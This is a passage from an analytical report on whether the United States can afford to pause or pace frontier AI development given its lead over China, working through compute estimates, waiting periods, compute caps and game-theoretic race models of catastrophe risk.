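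*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that if Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's speed would fall to 0.5. A six-month lead over Moonshot would then allow a year's pause, and an American leader at half speed would never lose its lead. But this is one company's reported expectation about losing all access, and the rule allows for licences. Other Chinese companies may depend less on rented chips, and the fastest company determines k for the country.

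Export controls could also loosen. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of a more advanced chip.

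An Astral Codex Ten article treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold advantage is then worth about four to seven months. The same article estimates that the safety laws under discussion at the time, mostly testing and disclosure, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. By the same conversion, a 2% increase uses up three to six days of lead. Ordinary safety testing therefore takes little of a lead, but pausing and pacing take more and have to be justified separately.

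### The case that the United States can afford it

Parrack made that argument in October 2026 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He means measures such as a cap on the compute companies use for research, while they keep selling their models. He thinks the few months' lead in research matters less than the lead in compute, which would take China years to overcome.

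The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That compute is spread over several companies, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models.

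The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed grows as the square root of compute, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its own compute. It could instead use twice its rival's compute, or 57% of its own, and work about 1.4 times as fast as its rival. Its lead would keep growing by about 0.4 months each month, and the other 43% of its compute would be free for safety and security.

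The estimate also makes it less worrying if the follower catches up. If the leader paused until its six-month lead was gone and then returned to full speed, 1.9 times the follower's, it would gain 0.9 months per month and regain the full lead in under seven months.

Parrack adds that rushing can itself cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He also points out that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies in its economy and military. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 15.

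The United States seems to be well ahead of China in compute, though estimates of the gap differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the ratio at roughly seven in November 2026.

The inference from more compute to faster progress is much weaker. A laboratory that progressed 1.9 times as fast as its rival would add nearly 11 months to its lead every year. But the American lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about six months in October 2026.

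The same puzzle appears among individual companies. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI did together. By the square-root rule, Anthropic should have been working more than three times as fast as either. Yet in June 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released a model only about six months behind the American frontier.

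Parrack could answer that his estimate is for laboratories at equal capability. A follower can copy what the leader has to discover, so it moves faster than its compute suggests. He also expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, which would make the past a poor guide. Both replies are reasonable. But if China has stayed close by copying, a leader that slowed to China's unaided speed could still see its lead shrink while there was something left to copy. And if the advantage from automated research is only now appearing, the figure of 1.9 is a forecast that nobody has yet checked against results.

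Alternatively, a constant advantage in compute may produce a constant lead instead of a growing one. In the time-horizon model, two countries whose compute grows at the same rate improve at the same rate, and the one with less compute stays a fixed distance behind. This fits the record since 2023 better than a growing lead does. The United States could then use its existing lead to pause, and could recover some of the lost ground afterward by training larger models. But it would not be improving faster than its follower, so any sustained slowdown would shrink its lead.

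China could also pool its chips. The AI Futures Project once imagined a single Chinese project with 10% of the world's compute, two thirds of China's total, facing an American leader with 15% to 20%. The American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute and, on the square-root rule, 1.2 to 1.4 times the speed. Those figures are based on the United States having five times as much compute as China. If it had nine times as much, and each project had the same share of its country's compute as before, the leader would be 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. Parrack's conclusion therefore holds even with pooling, if his estimate of national compute is right.

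His case is strongest for a moderate slowdown that all the leading American companies join, with chip controls still in place and better security against theft. It is much weaker for a long pause, during which the leader makes no progress and its advantage in research speed is useless.

### How much delay would safety need?

Lifland expects safety work to take many years because he doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research. His group has also estimated how much time some milder measures would gain.

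A waiting period is a fixed time during which a company may not use a new model to develop further models. Lifland reports estimates of its effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as a starting point for legislation, would gain more time than the 14 days that Anthropic has agreed to try. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

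| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone slips by more because the waits add up. Each model starts helping with research late, so its successor arrives late and then has to wait as well.

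A six-week delay to a single pretraining run, the long first stage of training, achieves far less. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is a little higher. The company's other research continues during the six weeks, so a developer could announce such a delay and lose hardly any of its lead.

The longer waiting period would narrowly fit within a six-month lead. If Chinese developers kept their speed and adopted no waiting periods of their own, the American lead would shrink to about four months at the first milestone and to between one and two and a half months at the second.

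Lifland and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, under which companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. That wait is longer than the lead, so Chinese researchers might be working with models at least as good as those their American rivals were allowed to use.

A cap on compute would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies be allowed to use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, before the cap, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities. Cutting that to 15% would leave it with a little under a quarter of its former compute for capabilities and, by the square-root rule, about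 half its former speed.

A year's delay is twice the American lead, so the United States would stay ahead only if Chinese progress were also delayed by at least six months, whether by chip controls, by having weaker American models to copy, or by a slowdown of China's own. Larsen and Dean nevertheless think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

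By the same formula, a developer with a six-month lead can pause fully for T months only if the follower slows to 6/T of its current speed or less. For a one-year pause, the follower would have to slow to half its current speed, and for a two-year pause, to a quarter. For five years, which is one reading of "many", it would have to slow to a tenth. Losing access to American models would be very unlikely to slow China that much, and chip controls would have to work far better than they have so far. A five-year pause would almost certainly require China to slow down by choice, which is why Lifland's group wants an early American pause to serve as an opening for negotiations.

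## Does a closer follower lead the front-runner to take more risk?

In most formal models of a race, a leader with a close follower takes fewer precautions than one with a distant follower, because it would lose its lead if it slowed down as much. The size of the effect depends on how badly the follower wants to stop the leader from winning and how much luck decides the winner. These models describe what rational players would do under stated assumptions, and none measures what companies or governments have done.

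### The leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. In the simplest case, there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability.

A team's capability, c, measures how good it is at building AI. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

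A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. If its rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds its rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake if

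s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

For example, suppose e is 0.6 and the lead is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.24 if it let the leader win. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to about 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 83%.

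These leads are fractions of the time complete safety would take. If complete safety would take 20 months, a six-month lead is 0.3. If it would take five years, the same lead is 0.1. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader spends ten months on safety in both cases, which is half of what it needs in the first and a sixth in the second.

The leader can spend ten months on safety with a lead of only six because the follower spends four months on its own precautions. This leaves the follower just short of winning. In general, a leader that is L months ahead spends L/e months on safety, where e is the enmity, up to the amount it needs. The follower skips precautions entirely only when enmity is 1, and the leader can then spend no more than its lead.

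### Reducing enmity

The leader's safety level, shown in the table, depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so cutting enmity to a third has the same effect as tripling the lead.

| Lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

A leader takes complete precautions when enmity is no larger than its lead. But a closer race can still reduce safety when enmity is low. When the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls by 0.5 if enmity is 0.2 and by only 0.2 if enmity is 1, because safety was already lower at the higher level of enmity.

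Armstrong and his co-authors give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader cuts corners because the follower might overtake it, and how willing the follower is to try depends on how it feels about the leader winning. In the race between the United States and China, American risk-taking would therefore depend on how bad an American victory looks to China. Amodei wants a large American lead partly because he fears Chinese dominance. If pursuing that lead convinces China that it would be dominated instead, China's enmity will grow along with the lead, and the United States may end up no safer.

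Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add another way, a pledge by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less because the winnings are shared, so the follower has less reason to take risks.

Suppose the winner has pledged to give away half its prize, and both teams value the donated half at 80% of what it would be worth to them as winners. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.6 falls to 0.33. A leader that is 0.1 ahead then raises its safety from 0.17 to 0.30, and one that is 0.3 ahead raises it from 0.50 to 0.90. The pledge only works if the follower believes the winner will honour it. That is hard for a rival state to believe, especially if the winner's AI has made it too powerful for anyone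 to enforce the pledge.

### Why knowing your rival can be dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared what happens when teams know both teams' capabilities, only their own, or neither. They found that teams are safest when they know neither. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, but it knows that cutting corners makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

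The comparison between the other two cases is less simple. In the model, each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more and corner-cutting matter less. For two teams with an enmity of 0.6, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
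|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

When μ is 2 or 3, it is more dangerous for teams to know both capabilities than to know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If teams know both capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners when they are close in capability.

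When μ is 1, the result reverses. Two weak teams are now quite likely, and some pairs that would have cut corners don't, because they learn that one of them has a comfortable lead. At the highest enmity, however, knowing both capabilities is never safer.

Learning how far behind the follower is makes a leader less careful if the follower is close, but lets the leader slow down if the follower is far behind. A leader that wrongly believes its follower is close may cut corners unnecessarily, which is the danger in Bostrom's example of the Allied bomb.

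### When the leader might lose anyway

Armstrong's better-scoring team always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. If one team's score is higher by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better score always wins and the results become the same as Armstrong's.

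Luck weakens the effect of a close follower. The table compares Armstrong's case with one where m is 6, solved from the paper's payoffs with an enmity of 0.6. The chance of disaster accounts for the possibility of either team winning.

| Lead | Leader's safety, no luck | Chance of disaster, no luck | Leader's safety, m = 6 | Chance of disaster, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.72 | 34% |
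| 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.59 | 43% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.56 | 44% |

When luck also affects who wins, a closer follower still makes disaster more likely, but by less. Shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster by 9 percentage points, compared with 33 without luck. Both teams cut fewer corners because doing so no longer guarantees a win. Armstrong's prediction that two evenly matched teams take no precautions at all results from leaving luck out.

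Emery-Xu and his co-authors also found that whether it is safer to make capabilities public depends on how much luck matters. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for both teams' capabilities to be public if m is below about 6, and safer for each team to know only its own if m is above that. They expect races to be less decisive (lower m) early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, publishing capabilities would make a race safer at first and more dangerous later.

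Four historical cases illustrate the argument:

- **Missiles:** In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without showing what it had. The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
- **Space:** The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was ahead, but not by much. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.
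- **South Africa's bomb:** South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start a race.
- **The nuclear treaty:** Most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept a treaty against building weapons instead of trying to catch up.

The missile case is the most useful here, because a country that thought it was far behind raced hard instead of giving up. The four cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. For instance, many countries without nuclear weapons have allies who protect them.

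The American and Chinese AI companies are closest to the space case. Public tests show a gap of months, and each side can try most of the other's best released models. If the race is now decisive, Emery-Xu and colleagues find this combination the most dangerous. If luck still matters a lot, the public tests probably reduce the danger.

### When states can choose to pause

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. A government that fears human extinction might think a disaster is worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model of two states deciding whether to stop racing towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost everything).

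Each state either races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. The authors base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends mainly on three quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, where a cost of 1 is as bad as a safe victory is good

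The paper calls the cautious option a moratorium, but it is closer to pacing than to a complete stop. A state that chooses it can still win, and if both choose it, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely.

A leader facing a racing follower chooses to pause if C is at least

[0.85W / 0.15] × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] × q − 1

where q = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)) is the leader's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty. As the gap closes, q rises towards one half, and so does the cost needed to make the leader pause.

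A mutual pause has a different threshold. It holds if neither state would gain by secretly racing, and the follower is the more tempted of the two. The follower keeps to the pause if C is at least

[W / 0.15] × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] × (1 − q) − 1

The table gives both thresholds for a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| Lead | Cost at which the leader pauses even if the follower races | Cost at which a mutual pause holds |
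|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any cost | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |

A closer follower makes the leader much less willing to pause alone, which supports the lead argument. But it also makes a mutual pause easier to keep, because a close follower already has a good chance of winning safely and so has less to gain from racing. A distant follower will probably lose if both states are careful, so racing is its only real chance.

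Suppose both states put the cost at 3.5. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses and the follower races. With a lead of 0.1, each state wants to do whatever the other does. The follower would keep to a mutual pause, but the leader races if it expects the follower to race, so the outcome depends on trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the whole race to superintelligence this way.

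More uncertainty also favours pausing. When the states are level, raising σ to 0.2 lowers the minimum cost at which a state pauses alone from 8.9 to 2.2. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in its formula, so σ works like the luck in Emery-Xu's model.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that losing control would be very bad. They cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good, as most of the thresholds require.

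### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't make states more careful. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a technology that could ruin both of them. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The ruin is equally bad for a player in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison and only the prize for deploying first matters. Making the catastrophe worse then widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

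The two models differ on whether one state's caution can prevent a disaster. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and that waiting only lets the rival take the same risk first. In the moratorium model, a careful state might still win, and then nobody deploys the dangerous version. Tan's model is closer to the situation of a leader whose close follower won't stop, while the moratorium model is closer to that of a leader with a long lead.

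*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a simpler game in which the follower's closeness doesn't matter. A mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, and a state that breaks the pause races alone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause holds as long as the chance of doom is above 10%. The follower's position would affect the result only if pausing states continued to compete.

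### How much the assumptions matter

All the main race models above assume that someone wins a decisive prize, but so far nobody has. American companies have repeatedly taken the lead from one another without ending the race, and a follower that loses one round can come back in the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If they are right, enmity should be lower and a closer follower less dangerous than the models suggest. But a government that expects a decisive prize will race for it even if that expectation is wrong.

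*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It models three equally capable laboratories. If a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 49% if the head start multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and rises to 81% if it multiplies them by about 6. Gan chose the starting figures for illustration. Because the laboratories are level, the model tests the effect of the prize's value rather than the size of the lead.

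The assumption of a single winner can also understate the danger from a follower. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a real follower's models could cause one before or after it loses the race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors tried counting both teams' precautions. If the two count equally and enmity is 0.6, teams that don't know their capabilities choose safety levels 30% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless they were already at or near complete safety. Each team benefits less from its own precautions because the other team's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

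Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level only once. Real developers can slow down, watch their rival and speed up again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that firms able to do this may both pause. In a model where players act over time, a closer follower can even lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), players learn more about a risky technology as they wait. When enmity is high, the most dangerous follower is one that is behind but still capable enough to win by cutting corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the follower is very weak, catching up raises the risk, as in Armstrong's model.

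That reversal is the best objection to treating every lost month of lead as a loss of safety. A hostile follower six months behind might be more reckless than one that is level with the leader, because it has more reason to gamble. But a leader with a level follower has no lead left to use for a pause.

The assumption that safety always slows development is the easiest to adjust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise derives a race to the bottom only if alignment slows the growth of capability. If complete safety reduces capability by k units instead of one in Armstrong's model, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(ke), up to a maximum of 1. Halving k therefore raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.6, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises it from 0.17 to 0.33.

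Some safety work doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage overall, so developers have reason to do it however close the follower is. Customers won't pay for an agent that ignores their instructions, and Parrack points out that rushing can cause delays. The models apply to the remaining work, such as months of testing for a rare failure that no customer has noticed.

Developers may also take more risk elsewhere when safety becomes easier to achieve. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they race faster instead, the chance falls only to 66%.

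## Can a leader slow down while a follower keeps racing?

A leader can slow down for a while without being overtaken, but in the models it wants to do so only if racing is very dangerous or if it expects the follower to slow down too once the two are level. A larger lead gives it more time to slow down but may make it less willing to, because it has more to give up. Unlike the main race models above, most of the models below let developers adjust their behavior as they observe each other.

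### When distant rivals give up

In economists' models of patent races, a follower gives up if the leader can match anything it does, because it will lose however much it spends. The leader can then take its time. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that under some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to make the follower give up. But a follower that can leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery, has a reason to stay in the race. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that firms try harder as the gap between them narrows.

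These results favour the lead argument, since a leader whose follower had given up could pause without risking its lead. But Chinese developers have trailed by months since at least 2023 and have kept going. One likely reason is that a second-best model still earns money, unlike second place in a patent race. Copying also helps a follower close the gap cheaply. And the follower in a patent race gives up because the leader would speed up if challenged, so a leader that promised to stay slow would give it a reason to rejoin the race.

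Patent races also lack a shared disaster, so neither firm has any reason to slow down for safety.

### Racing past a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, adds the disaster. The model works as follows:

1. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.
2. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1.
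3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard rate may rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βR), where A is its own capability and R is its rival's. Profit therefore grows at a rate of α times the firm's own speed minus β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

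A leader at the threshold can pace by moving at speed g, which carries no risk. If the follower races, it closes the gap at speed 1 − g.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, possibly changing hazard. There are three cases:

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | Range when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
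|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

An outcome is stable here if neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone.

If both firms speed up from g to 1, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so racing together is worthwhile for them only if the hazard is below that cutoff. If the rival will race whatever the leader does, its effect on the leader's profit is the same either way, so the leader's cutoff is (1 − g)α, the whole gain from its own extra speed.

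Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each races if it expects the other to race. The paper works through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, where a lead of 1 is the distance a racing firm covers in one unit of time. Payoffs are discounted future profits, weighted by the chance of survival and expressed as multiples of the leader's current profit. Racing at once is worth 0.3448. Pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader won't slow down for a rival that always races. If the rival will also pace once it has caught up, pacing is worth about 0.370, and the leader slows down.

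In both cases, the follower races while it is behind. It has good reason to, because the leader is more willing to wait when the gap is small. A leader therefore can't tell from the follower's current speed whether it will pace later.

A leader can also wait too long to pause. Its existing models remain dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up with them, and the longer that takes, the less a pause is worth. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will pause if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold, and will otherwise race forever.

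### Is a leader with a larger lead more willing to wait?

For a leader at the threshold, the value of pacing until the follower catches up is

1/B + (V − 1/B) × e^(−BG/(1 − g))

where G is the lead, V is the value of what happens once the firms are level, and B = r + β − gα, with r the discount rate. In the example, B is 3. V is 0.4 if both firms then pace and 0.3448 if both race. The table applies the formula to longer leads.

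| Lead | Race at once | Pace until caught, then both race | Pace until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 0.2 | 0.3448 | 0.3368 | 0.3534 |
| 0.3 | 0.3448 | 0.3352 | 0.3444 |

A leader that is 0.1 or 0.2 ahead would rather wait for a follower that will pace. A leader that is 0.3 ahead would rather race, because its lead would shrink for three times as long as a lead of 0.1 before joint pacing began. In this case, a closer follower makes the leader more willing to slow down.

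The result is different when racing is more dangerous. At an effective hazard of 1.2, racing at once is worth 0.3125 to the leader. Pacing until caught is worth 0.3219 with a lead of 0.1 and 0.3299 with a lead of 0.3, even if the follower never slows down. A longer lead then gives the leader more safe time, which it wants to use. The lead argument therefore holds in this model when the danger is great enough that the leader would slow down whatever the follower does.

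The effect of a close follower also depends on how firms make money. In the September model, extra capability raises the leader's profit by the same percentage however close the follower is. The main example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is a market that firms divide according to their capability. The percentage gain from a small advance is then proportional to the rival's share, so it is five times as large for a leader with half the market as for one with 90%. Firms in that model can stop only once and permanently, and the last one still developing stops when the hazard outweighs this gain. A closer follower therefore makes the leader go further before it stops.

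AI companies probably face some of both effects. They compete for the same customers, but better models have also greatly enlarged the market.

### The threat to start racing again

Once two firms are level, each can keep the other slow by threatening to race. Suppose both are at the threshold in the earlier example and the hazard above it is a constant 0.9. Pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 0.345. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up gains nothing, because its rival sees this and immediately speeds up too.

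*Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The condition on the hazard makes the threat believable, because above the cutoff a firm might prefer to stay slow even after its rival cheated.

A follower that is far behind can't use this threat. It is already racing to catch up, so it can't threaten to stop holding back. Only a follower that has caught up, or nearly caught up, can offer the leader something in return for slowing down. This supports part of the counterweight argument.

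The threat is weaker if firms can hide what they have built. The paper also considers a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can race in secret for the length of the delay and keep the lead it gains, even after its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, because the lower danger of racing discourages cheating less. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay, which is a good argument for the access Amodei wants companies to give them.

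Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem when stopping is permanent. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. Learning sooner prevents endless racing, but each firm still wants to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. In the July model, disaster is certain if trust is low enough. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

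### How much time a pause might gain

Unlike the examples so far, Gan's November 2026 paper on prizes and shared hazard has a natural scale in months or years. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Better models speed up research, and safety knowledge makes every later model less dangerous. At the starting rate, a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the later danger.

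In Gan's calculation, three racing laboratories each put half their compute into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the reward for arriving early so that laboratories would choose to race at this speed. The calculation therefore shows what such a race would require, but does not predict that one will happen.

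If the laboratories followed the common rule that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one followed it, the other two would still put 35% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. A racing laboratory would accept another month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires. Most of that difference comes from the prize for getting ahead. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25% instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%.

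These laboratories have no foreign rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower that is six months behind and keeps racing. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries. Fewer of these remain to be used as the follower closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 12 months is another figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan derived the 81% from it. If the share were 40%, the simpler version of the formula would give a catch-up time of less than eight months.

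Under the common rule, the follower would now overtake the leader after about 14 months. The table shows the leader's other options.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Use 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
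| Use 2.5% for capability research and 5% for safety | 57% | 83% |
| Do research with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |
| Cap the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

With safety research held at 5% of compute, the best constant speed that preserves the lead leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% when there is no foreign follower. In this model, the follower adds risk both by limiting how far the leader can slow down and through its own AI, which accounts for 33 of the 57 percentage points.

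The last two policies are worse than racing if whoever finishes first ends the danger. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and has dangerous models too. Making researchers use older models is similar to the waiting periods that Anthropic and others have proposed. Gan's result is a reason to ask when a waiting period would slow the leader most, though the result depends heavily on the assumption that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race.

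A 12-month pause greatly reduces risk in the first column of results, which shows Gan's main case. Gan assumes there that a leader that finishes first can make the follower's AI safe or stop its development. In the second column, the leader can do neither, and the pause barely reduces risk unless the follower's safety work also improves. If the follower does as much safety research as a leader at full speed, the risk after the leader's pause falls from 94% to 62%.

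In the model, a longer lead also allows a longer pause. If the leader's discoveries reached the follower half as fast, the longest pause would grow from 12 months to about 15. The chance of catastrophe after the pause would fall from 29% to 18%, mostly because the pause was longer. This is the clearest numerical support for the lead argument, provided that the leader spends the extra months on safety and that finishing first ends the danger.

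Even if both countries pause, the leader needs time to respond if the follower cheats. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and makes all its own discoveries needs only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Such a follower leaves the leader less time to detect cheating and restart.

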